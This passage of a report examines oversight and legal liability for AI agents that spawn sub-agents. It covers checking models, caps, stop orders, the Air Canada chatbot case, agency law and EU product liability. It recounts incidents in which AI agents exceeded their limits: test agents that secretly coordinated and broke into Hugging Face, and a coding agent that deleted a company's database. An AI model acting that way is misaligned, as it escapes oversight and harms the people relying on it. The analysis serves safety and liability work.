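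Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permission for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, they would grant access only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate. They want the system to require more effort from reviewers, such as a written reason, when stakes or uncertainty are high, and otherwise not to interrupt them. Frequent requests would cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop reacting to warnings because most are false.

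When a task is hard to verify, Tomašev and colleagues suggest dividing it until software or a person can check each part. "Chase overdue rent properly" is hard to check, but "no recipient has an open dispute" is quick to check if the ledger records disputes. This would also make the clerk's one approval far more useful, because the list could show each tenant's dispute status next to their name.

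Someone still has to judge the stakes. If the orchestrator does, the agent that dropped the exception also decides whether anyone gets a chance to notice the mistake. The provider could avoid this by attaching the rule to the tool, so that sending mail always requires approval, regardless of how the orchestrator judges the task. The provider would also have to assess actions together, since 14 letters that each seem minor can add up to a serious mistake.

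How much checking this saves depends on how well the system identifies its own doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A company that compares products by accuracy alone could therefore have a third more work to review.

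### Letting another model do the checking

Companies increasingly delegate routine approvals to a second AI model. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made one such system, "auto mode", the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In auto mode, the second model decides whether the user has authorised each action that could do real harm. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of the tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

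Sub-agents need extra checks because they receive the orchestrator's brief in place of a user's message, so anything in the brief seems to have the user's authority. Auto mode therefore examines the task when the orchestrator hands it over, and can refuse it. When the work is finished, the checking model reviews everything the sub-agent did and attaches a warning to the result if something looks wrong.

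| Test by Anthropic | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by staff's agents | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% by mistake |
| Real cases in which an agent went too far | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Dangerous commands also shown to human testers | 1,053 | Missed 11%; the testers missed 86.4% |

The first two results come from the original version and the third from August. At the first rate, a swarm making 4,000 similar tool calls would have about 16 blocked by mistake, which is tolerable because the agent can usually find another way. The 17% miss rate is less reassuring, and because it is based on only 52 cases, the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much higher miss rate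 of 81% in an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

The comparison with human testers is strong evidence that automated review works better than a tired person clicking "approve", at least for plainly dangerous commands. The rent task is harder. The checking model could compare the letter writer's brief with the clerk's request and notice that the exception was missing, but these tests don't show how often it would, because they measured dangerous actions rather than lost conditions. Later, when the sender tried to e-mail the tenant, a checking model built this way could not look up the dispute, because the ledger's contents arrived as the result of a tool call.

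### Caps and stop orders

A cap limits how much an orchestrator can start without further permission. The two usual kinds limit the number of sub-agents and the depth of the delegation chain, and a limit on depth does little without a limit on number. If every agent may start b sub-agents and the chain may be d layers deep, the total is

N = b + b² + … + b^d

If each agent starts five sub-agents, three layers (Claude Code's default depth) produce 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sub-agents. A provider that wants to keep the total at 20 has to set that limit directly and count every sub-agent toward it, whichever agent started it.

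Caps on time and spending address the failure that Reddit users reported most, an agent that keeps running without making progress. Caps on outside actions are probably more useful to the agency. The agency could let the assistant send three e-mails, then require a person to review its work before it sends the rest. No reasonable limit on the number of agents would have protected the tenant, because the assistant created only three.

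A cap on blocked actions can also stop an agent. Auto mode returns control to the user after the checking model has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the process.

Stopping one agent is simple, but a stop order has to reach its sub-agents and any further agents that they have started. Tomašev and colleagues propose "circuit breakers" that immediately cancel active credentials across the whole delegation chain when an agent behaves suspiciously. They do not test the idea, but a working version would need roughly these steps:

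1. The software stops accepting requests for new sub-agents, so that an agent cannot replace one that has just ended.
2. Starting from the agent that the user stopped, it follows the record of which agent started which, and cancels every descendant.
3. It revokes their credentials, in case an agent on another company's servers never receives the order.
4. It waits for each agent to confirm, and reports any that do not.
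5. It lists what the agents have already done and what they left unfinished.

The third step matters because a sub-agent's token can remain valid after the orchestrator's has expired or been revoked. The fifth matters because stopping the agents doesn't undo what they have already done. If the clerk noticed the mistake after seven letters had gone out, a perfect stop order would protect the other seven tenants, but the clerk would still need to know which tenants had been sent letters in order to telephone them. An abrupt stop can also do harm, for example by leaving a ledger half updated, so the provider should design each task to let the agents stop between steps.

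### Should large swarms be illegal?

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, considers all this inadequate for large groups of agents and says governments should outlaw such groups. Davenport has co-written a book on AI agents and does not oppose them in general. Davenport argues that agents need a human in the loop to behave well, and that people can follow only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". With more agents than that, neither one person nor a team could keep track of what they were doing, and the potential for trouble grows with their number.

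Davenport's main example is an incident in which OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents. By Davenport's account, the agents were told to work individually but found a way to exchange some 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Davenport also mentions the 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Some researchers hope that agents will monitor each other, but Davenport notes that these researchers admit nobody has worked out how.

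Davenport is right that nobody can follow 10,000 agents, and evidence from developers suggests that even ten is too many, but whether this justifies a ban is disputed. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats human attention as a scarce resource that a supervisor must allocate, with clear rules for when an agent has to pause and ask. On that view, a supervisor does not need to follow every agent as long as limits contain them, a person reviews the riskiest actions, and someone checks a sample of the rest.

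Sampling works well for common faults. If a share p of a swarm's actions is faulty, the chance of finding at least one faulty action in a random sample of n is about

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of 4,000 tool calls are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one faulty call, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Sampling is a poor way to catch a single serious mistake. A clerk who checked three of the 14 letters at random would have had a 21% chance of picking the one with the mistake. The reply to Davenport therefore depends on checking every irreversible action and sampling only the others.

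It also depends on the limits holding, and in the Hugging Face incident they failed. The incident is Davenport's best evidence, but it doesn't clearly support a cap of ten agents, because a small group with the same skills and equally weak barriers might also have got out. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database appears to have acted alone. People could confirm the Navier–Stokes proof by computer without reading the agents' messages, but that check couldn't show where the proof's ideas came from.

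A ban would also be difficult to enforce. A company could run nine agents for longer, or claim that 1,000 groups of nine are separate systems. Restricting what unsupervised agents can reach would address the danger more directly than restricting their number. But until companies can show that access restrictions work, Davenport's proposal has an advantage for agents with access to the open internet, because a smaller swarm can do less damage before somebody notices.

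### The overseer who takes the blame

A company can respond to worries about oversight by naming one person as responsible for the process. Suppose the letting agency adds an approval step after the complaint. Every afternoon the clerk receives a list of tenants and amounts that doesn't show which bills are disputed, and has two minutes to approve it before the office closes. A month later, another tenant with a disputed bill receives a demand, and the agency replies that the clerk approved it.

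The clerk is now in a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term from Elish to describe people who lack meaningful control over an outcome but whom a company puts into the delegation chain to absorb the liability. This arrangement is worse than having no overseer, because the agency can point to a human check and has less reason to fix the assistant.

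The clerk's approval would be meaningful if the clerk had the information that reveals the mistake, enough time to read it, the skill to judge it, and the power to refuse or stop the task without being penalised for the delay. If the list had shown "disputed" next to the tenant's name and the clerk had approved it anyway, some blame would be fair. Even then, the agency would have to consider how many lists it had asked the clerk to approve that day. A manager who knows that people caught only about one dangerous command in 20 after a long series of requests cannot reasonably expect the fiftieth approval to be careful.

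## Who is legally responsible for a sub-agent's output

The clerk told the assistant to leave out tenants who dispute their bills. The agency's managers never saw the demand, the provider wrote no instruction to send it, and the model developer did not know about the tenant. Each contributed to the mistake, but each can point to someone who contributed more.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

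The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to identify anyone who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what that person's acts and omissions helped to cause, with ignorance and compulsion as possible excuses. He argued against blaming only the person at the top, and also against spreading the blame over the whole organisation.

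People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could predict and control what the machine did. When a machine learns its behaviour, neither can fully predict it, and Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that blaming them would then be unjust.

Creating sub-agents at run time raises both the problem of many hands and the responsibility gap. A good trace helps with the first, because investigators can use it to see what each party contributed, but not with the second, because even a complete record of an unpredictable act doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it.

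One reply is that someone can be responsible because of their role, or because they decided to delegate, even if nobody foresaw the particular act. An employer usually has to pay when an employee causes an accident by driving carelessly on the job, even though the employer could not have predicted it. A business that chooses to work through others benefits from their work, so it seems fair that it should also bear the foreseeable costs. The letting agency could have predicted that an assistant that writes its own instructions would sometimes lose one, even though it could not have predicted this particular letter.

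This reply is more convincing for compensation than for blame. The agency may owe the tenant a refund even though nobody there behaved badly, and Matthias could still be right that nobody deserves moral criticism. The reply also doesn't settle how to divide the cost. The agency, the provider and the model developer all had a role, and the agency and the provider chose to rely on somebody else's system.

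### Accept liability or stop

Tomašev and colleagues use a chain of contracts to divide the costs of failed work. If A hires B and B hires C, A has no contract with C. When C's work fails, A claims against B, which cannot avoid liability by blaming C. B can then claim against C.

For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", which are points fixed by contract. At each one, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human for fresh authority.

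In the rent task, the natural place for a firebreak is just before the sender writes to tenants. At that point, either the provider has agreed to pay for any wrong demand, or the assistant pauses and shows the clerk the list. Providers would have to use the pause sparingly to avoid approval fatigue. If a provider charged a lot to accept liability for unsupervised letters, the agency could infer that the provider expected mistakes.

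The proposal needs a company behind each agent, because software has no money of its own. The orchestrator and its three sub-agents all belong to the same provider, so a firebreak between them would change nothing for the tenant. A firebreak would matter if the sender belonged to a separate mailing company. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that an agent should put money into escrow before it starts work, which would help if the company behind it later became insolvent. Both ideas are untested, and a provider has little reason to accept full liability unless customers demand it or the law requires it.

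### Agency law and the missing person

In law, "agent" has an older and narrower meaning. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another person, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The Restatement summarizes US case law and courts often follow it, though it is not a statute. A company counts as a person, but an official comment treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The orchestrator is therefore not an agent in this sense and cannot appoint a subagent.

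In law, a subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for a principal. Under the Restatement, the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

The letting agency is a legal agent, because it manages homes for landlords. If it hired a debt-collection firm to collect unpaid rent, that firm would be its subagent, and the agency would be liable to the landlord for the firm's carelessness even if it had chosen the firm with care. An AI assistant is a tool, so in a negligence claim the agency can argue that it chose and supervised the assistant properly. The landlord could therefore be worse off because the agency used software instead of a firm. Courts could avoid this by applying the subagent rule by analogy, so that a business is liable for an AI system as it would be for a firm doing the same job.

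The analogy helps the tenant less. Under section 2351 of the California Civil Code, an agent who lawfully appoints a sub-agent is not responsible to third persons for what the sub-agent does. The Restatement's rule concerns the agent's duty to the principal, so the two rules can coexist. But a court that borrowed the California rule might protect the landlord and not the tenant.

Other parts of agency law apply without treating software as a person. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz discusses one of them, apparent authority, which arises when a principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that an agent may act for the principal. When a business puts an AI agent in front of customers, it can be argued that the agent's statements are the business's own. The tenant received a letter in the agency's name and had no reason to doubt it, so the clerk's private instruction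 to the assistant would be a poor defence.

The firm also discusses ratification, in which a principal approves an unauthorised act after the fact by knowingly accepting its benefit. If the agency discovered that the late fee was wrong and kept the money, it could hardly argue that the assistant had exceeded its instructions.

The company that supplies an AI system may be a legal agent, even though the system cannot be. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims over Workday's software for screening job applicants to proceed, on the theory that the company had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The tenant could try a similar argument against the provider, but the comparison is imperfect because the court decided only that the claims could go ahead, and because federal discrimination law expressly covers an employer's agents.

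### Contracts that software makes or performs

Contract law has dealt with automated systems for longer. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Ohio's version, reproduced in the legal database Trellis, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what the agents did. Under the model statute, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and a person can act through a program. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule. Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that the Act validates an electronic agent's contract only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

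These rules leave little room for the excuse that nobody at the agency knew a sub-agent existed. They help less in deciding which company acted when one runs the software and another uses it. The United Nations trade law commission (UNCITRAL) addresses that question in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide for countries that want to enact it (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it.

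Under the Model Law, if the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing automated actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. According to the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged by factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not know about the individual operations. In the rent task, these factors point to the agency, not the provider. Because the agency acts for the landlord, ordinary agency law determines whether the landlord is also bound.

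An unexpected result is not enough to prevent attribution, but an optional article gives some relief. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if both of these are true:

- The party to whom the action belongs could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

For example, a tenant owes €2,000, and a sub-agent told to settle disputes quickly offers to cancel the debt for €20. The tenant accepts at once. The landlord could probably refuse to honour the deal, because the tenant must have realised that something had gone wrong. If the sub-agent had offered a 10% discount, the tenant could reasonably have believed it, and the landlord would have to accept the loss.

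The first condition may become harder to meet as these systems' weaknesses become better known. An agency that has read about orchestrators dropping conditions cannot easily argue that it had no reason to expect it.

Under contract law, if the tenancy agreement sets the late fee at €20 and the letter demands €50, the tenant still owes €20, because one side cannot normally change a contract by sending a wrong demand. Nobody needs a trace to establish this. But attribution does not decide who ultimately pays for the mistake. UNCITRAL's text expressly leaves liability to other laws, including any claim the agency has against the provider.

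### Negligence in choosing, configuring and supervising

A person who sues for negligence usually has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates. The tenant may have trouble meeting the last requirement, because many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. One common exception covers people who reasonably rely on a careless statement.

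#### The Air Canada chatbot

The Civil Resolution Tribunal applied that exception to a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date of their ticket. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page with the correct rule. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but received no refund.

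Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

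Evidence mattered as much as the legal principle. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff but did not produce the relevant part, so that defence failed. It also gave no evidence of the correct bereavement fare, so the tribunal inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 a flight.

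DLA Piper (2026) compares the decision with a German ruling, now under appeal, on a company's chatbot. The firm sees a possible trend of courts in effect holding companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots tell people. Strict liability goes further than the tribunal's reasoning, which relied on a finding of negligence. In practice the difference may be small if a court treats a wrong answer as negligent unless the company shows what it did to prevent it.

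The reasoning extends easily to sub-agents. If the agency is responsible for a letter whether a person or a program wrote it, it should also be responsible to the tenant when several programs contributed. Moffatt's case is still weak authority for harder disputes. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, it concerned a statement rather than an action such as deleting a database, and Air Canada didn't try to blame the chatbot's supplier.

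#### What reasonable care might mean

A court could more practically ask how the agency and the provider behaved before and during the task, since nobody could expect the agency to predict every brief.

| Stage | The letting agency | The provider |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Did it try the assistant on accounts that included disputed bills? | Did it test whether its chosen model keeps conditions when it writes briefs? |
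| Configuring | Did it limit whom the sender could write to? | Did it give sub-agents the user's original request? |
| Supervising | Did somebody compare the recipients with the list of disputes? | Did it act on complaints about earlier mistakes? |

The agency should not satisfy the last stage by making the clerk approve lists too quickly to check them. That would make the clerk a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they had no time to catch. The tenant would struggle to show that the model developer owed them a duty, because the developer sold a general-purpose model, the provider decided how to use it, and the developer never dealt with the tenant. A claim would be more plausible if the developer had recommended its model for this kind of work while knowing that it often dropped conditions.

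Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. If the agency and the provider both answer every question in the table well and the letter still goes out, nobody has been negligent and the tenant bears the loss. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, describes the risk to companies that jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable, and therefore as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Monroy advises companies to document their risk controls. Companies gain more from these records if they use them to find their mistakes as well as to impress a jury.

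#### AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the harm. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The prohibition applies to all three companies in the rent task, since the model developer and the provider developed AI and the agency used it.

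The law alone doesn't make any of them liable. In a negligence case, the tenant would still have to show a lack of ordinary care, which a California Legislature analysis of the bill describes as the state's existing general rule. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". A sub-agent is presumably neither a person nor an entity, so a provider that wants to share the blame has to name a company or a human being.

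A provider cannot defend itself by arguing that the orchestrator acted on its own, but it may be able to make part of that case by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the orchestrator's choice. The two arguments rely on much the same facts, so courts will have to decide where one ends and the other begins. The foreseeability argument should be weak for a common failure, such as a lost instruction, but it could succeed for a new kind of failure.

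#### Other rulings and officials

Other decisions place responsibility on companies. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, describes a German court's ruling in June 2026 that Google is liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. In the United States, Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa expects responsibility to fall on whoever designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence, but in the rent task no single company did all three.

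Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity deals more directly with agents that act for a user. It concerns Comet, a browser whose agent can shop on a customer's behalf, and rests partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted a preliminary order against Perplexity and sent the case back to the lower court. According to Enterprise DNA, the appeals court left open whether users of such an agent could be liable under the act. The case therefore does not yet settle how to divide responsibility between the company that supplies an agent and the person who uses it.

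### Product liability in the European Union

Under product liability, even a careful company can be liable, because the injured person has to prove only that a product was defective and that the defect caused their damage. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this rule to software, including software that runs in the cloud. According to a European Parliament summary, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. A product that is substantially modified, including through a software update, can count as new, so an assistant first sold in 2025 could later come under the new rules.

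#### Why the rent demand is outside it

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes; and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover financial loss alone, so the tenant cannot use it to recover a wrong late fee. PocketOS, the company whose live database a coding agent deleted, could not have claimed for its business data either.

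The rules would cover the tenant if the example were slightly different. Suppose the assistant also controls the heating. In January, the clerk asks it to switch off the heating in empty flats, except where the tenant is only on holiday. The orchestrator leaves this exception out of the brief, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins a tenant's furniture. The tenant can now claim for damaged property, although the orchestrator made the same mistake as before.

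#### The provider and the model developer

Under the directive, the provider is a manufacturer, and so is a company that puts its own name on somebody else's product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises that this covers firms that sell agents under their own brand. The letting agency would ordinarily be only a user, but it would become a manufacturer if it offered the assistant to landlords under its own name.

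A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The provider would not be excused because the assistant behaved unpredictably, since a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm. The provider also couldn't avoid liability on the ground that the faulty sub-agent didn't exist when the assistant was sold. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from software still under their control. This exception is very important for sub-agents created at run time, because they all come into existence after the sale.

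The provider could still try to prove that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. That would be difficult if the defect were a dropped instruction, because researchers have repeatedly described such failures. Member states may also remove this defence for some kinds of product.

The model developer may be liable as the maker of a defective component. The definition of a component covers digital services that a product needs to work, so it probably includes a model that the provider calls over the internet. If both companies are liable, the tenant can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. But the developer has a defence if the defect is due to the design of the provider's product or to the provider's instructions. It could argue that its model correctly followed instructions from a badly designed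 orchestrator. That defence would be less convincing if the same model also ran the orchestrator, because the model would then have written the faulty brief.

#### Evidence and presumptions

The directive's evidence rules make it especially relevant to hidden sub-agents. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and compile it in an understandable form. Trade secrets are not automatically exempt, but the court can restrict who sees them. Sakana AI could therefore ask a court to keep its routing information confidential, but probably could not withhold it merely because it is valuable.

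The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court requires.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of damage. This includes a failure to provide logging that the law requires.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

A claimant may also find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its connection with the damage, for example because they would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. They then need to show only that the defect or the connection is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

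A defendant has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, which is a weakness. A provider that stores every brief may have to hand over the one that dropped the exception, while a provider that never recorded its briefs has none to disclose and could be better off, unless the law required it to log them. The rule on excessive difficulty reduces this advantage, because a court may decide that the missing record makes the case harder to prove. Encryption causes a related problem, because if a developer's machine holds a brief only as ciphertext, the claimant has to seek the readable text from the company with the key.

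#### The law that the Commission withdrew

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive on AI liability, for claims based on fault. It would have made such claims easier to prove and been more likely to cover financial losses. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In an October 2026 debate, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for AI liability rules to return, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act is enough. The AI Act may prevent some harm, but a tenant who has already paid a wrong fee needs a way to get the money back. Whether the tenant can do so depends, for now, mainly on each country's contract and negligence law.

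### How contract terms move the loss

The agency may have to compensate the tenant first, then recover the money from the provider. How much it recovers can depend more on its contract with the provider than on who made the mistake. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report that found standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. Under that cap, an agency paying €200 a month could recover at most €2,400. If a batch of wrong demands cost it €30,000 in refunds, legal advice and lost income from landlords who left, it would bear the other €27,600, even if it could prove that the assistant caused the entire loss.

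Providers can reasonably argue for a cap on liability. They charge a small fee and cannot see what each customer will do with the product, so unlimited liability might force them to raise prices for everyone or refuse risky customers. The agency also knows better than the provider what a wrong letter would cost. But the agency can't inspect the orchestrator or change how it writes briefs. The provider can fix the fault, but a cap that low gives it little financial reason to do so.

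Other terms and rules divide the loss differently:

| Arrangement | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A cap at 12 months of fees | The provider up to the cap, and the agency above it |
| JPMorgan Chase's position on bank logins | The customer who gave them to an agent |
| EU product liability | The manufacturer, whatever its terms provide |
| A liability firebreak | The party that agreed to answer for the rest of the chain |

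ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase announced its position on 13 October 2026. The bank's argument is understandable, since the bank cannot tell a careful agent from a careless one. The position is harsher on a customer who gave the logins to one assistant and did not know that sub-agents would use them. In the EU, the directive would not help the customer recover the lost money.

A liability cap binds only the parties to the contract, so the provider's terms cannot reduce what the agency owes the tenant. Under the directive, a manufacturer also cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. A manufacturer can agree not to reclaim compensation from a small software company whose component it uses, but the injured person can still claim in full.

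Goryachev reports that the legal teams of some large business customers now negotiate for audit trails, notice of model changes and ways to shut an agent down. A small letting agency may lack the bargaining power to do this, so standard terms could help it more. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting model terms for business contracts at the European Law Institute, together with UNCITRAL (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026), but the institute has not yet adopted them.

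### Which claims fail without records

The tenant would normally start with the agency, which sent the letter, or the landlord, who has the tenancy agreement with them. The remaining claims are against parties further up the chain, and each needs more detailed evidence than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | If nobody kept the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant against the agency or landlord, to cancel the demand or recover the fee | The letter, the tenancy agreement and proof of any payment | It can succeed |
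| Agency against the provider, for the unwanted demand | The clerk's request, the sent letters and the list of disputes | It can succeed, up to any cap |
| Agency against the provider, for the wrong late fee | The ledger as it was that day, the ledger reader's report, and the letter writer's brief and draft | It probably fails |
| Provider against the model developer | The exact input and output, and the version of the model | It almost certainly fails |

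The tenant is in much the same position as Moffatt, who needed a screenshot but not the chatbot's internal records. Whether the tenant can recover anything for worry or wasted time depends on which kinds of harm the law recognises, not on the trace.

The agency can also prove its first claim without the briefs, because the clerk gave an explicit instruction and the assistant sent a letter that violated it. The orchestrator and all three sub-agents belong to the provider, so the agency doesn't have to show which of them lost the exception. But it needs a copy of the request that the provider could not have edited, and a contract that requires the provider to follow instructions with reasonable care.

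The wrong late fee is different because the mistake could have started in the agency's own ledger or with one of the provider's sub-agents. The agency cannot show which without the ledger reader's report and the letter writer's brief, and the party that brings the claim usually has to prove it. If the provider withholds its log, a court might infer that it has something to hide, as the tribunal did with Air Canada's missing evidence. That inference is much weaker if the provider deleted the log after 30 days under terms the agency had accepted.

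The provider faces a similar problem if it wants the model developer to share the cost. It would have to show that the model, given a proper instruction, behaved worse than the developer had promised. If the provider used Fugu Ultra, it may not know which company to sue.

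## What regulators and standards require

Some of the letting agency's claims would fail only because nobody had kept the right record. A court cannot recreate a missing record, but a regulator can require companies to keep records and check their systems before anything goes wrong. The most detailed rules of this kind are in the European Union's AI Act. Many do not apply yet, and some will never apply to routine tasks such as chasing rent.

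### What applies now and what the EU postponed

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its rules for "high-risk" systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed those rules.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025, with two additions on 2 December 2026 |
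| Duties of companies that supply general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties with fines | 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI, and marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 (systems already on sale had until 2 December to mark content) |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, including the duties on logs, oversight and suppliers | 2 December 2027 |
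| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, still gives the old deadline of 2 August 2026 for duties that now start 16 months later. Its account of the duties is still useful.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A company that follows one of these standards is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Until the rest are published, providers have to work out for themselves what a sufficient log looks like.

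The Omnibus also clarifies an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply. Such a system is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling the same version. An orchestrator first sold in November 2027 could therefore create new sub-agents at run time for years without having to comply, because its own design would not have changed. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change, but the text doesn't settle this. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

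### Which tasks count as high-risk

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the main high-risk uses, which include sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing people's credit. Chasing overdue rent is not among them, so the Act would not require the provider of the letting agency's assistant to log the three briefs, even after 2027.

Suppose the clerk instead asks the assistant to judge whether people applying for a flat are creditworthy, and to ignore any debt that an applicant disputes. The orchestrator again leaves the exception out of the briefs, and an applicant loses the flat over a debt they never owed. The mistake is the same as in the rent task, but assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use.

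The transparency rules already apply to both tasks. If the assistant answers a tenant's reply to the demand, the tenant must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI. The provider must also mark generated text in a form that software can detect, with some exceptions. Neither rule requires anyone to disclose how many agents worked on the letter or whose models they used.

### Which company has which duties

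The Act divides duties among providers, deployers (the letting agency in the rent task) and companies that supply general-purpose models (the model developer). The provider is whoever puts the system on the market under their own name, even if another company developed it for them. A sub-agent cannot hold any of these roles, because they are limited to people and organisations.

The EU AI Act doesn't mention AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes the view that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". It also calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary" and does not discuss agents that create others. Law firm Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* likewise finds no dedicated EU regime for agents, only a set of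 overlapping laws.

A sub-agent is probably part of the assistant rather than a separate AI system. The Commission reasons that an agent usually counts as a system because it has some form of interface. A letter-writing sub-agent that only the orchestrator can reach has no user interface of its own. Treating each sub-agent as a separate system would also be unworkable for high-risk tasks, because the provider would have to assess each one before it existed. But if the orchestrator hands work to another company's finished agent, that agent is more plausibly a separate system with its own provider.

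#### When the letting agency becomes a provider

A deployer can become a provider without building a system itself. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's official copy of the current text, this happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

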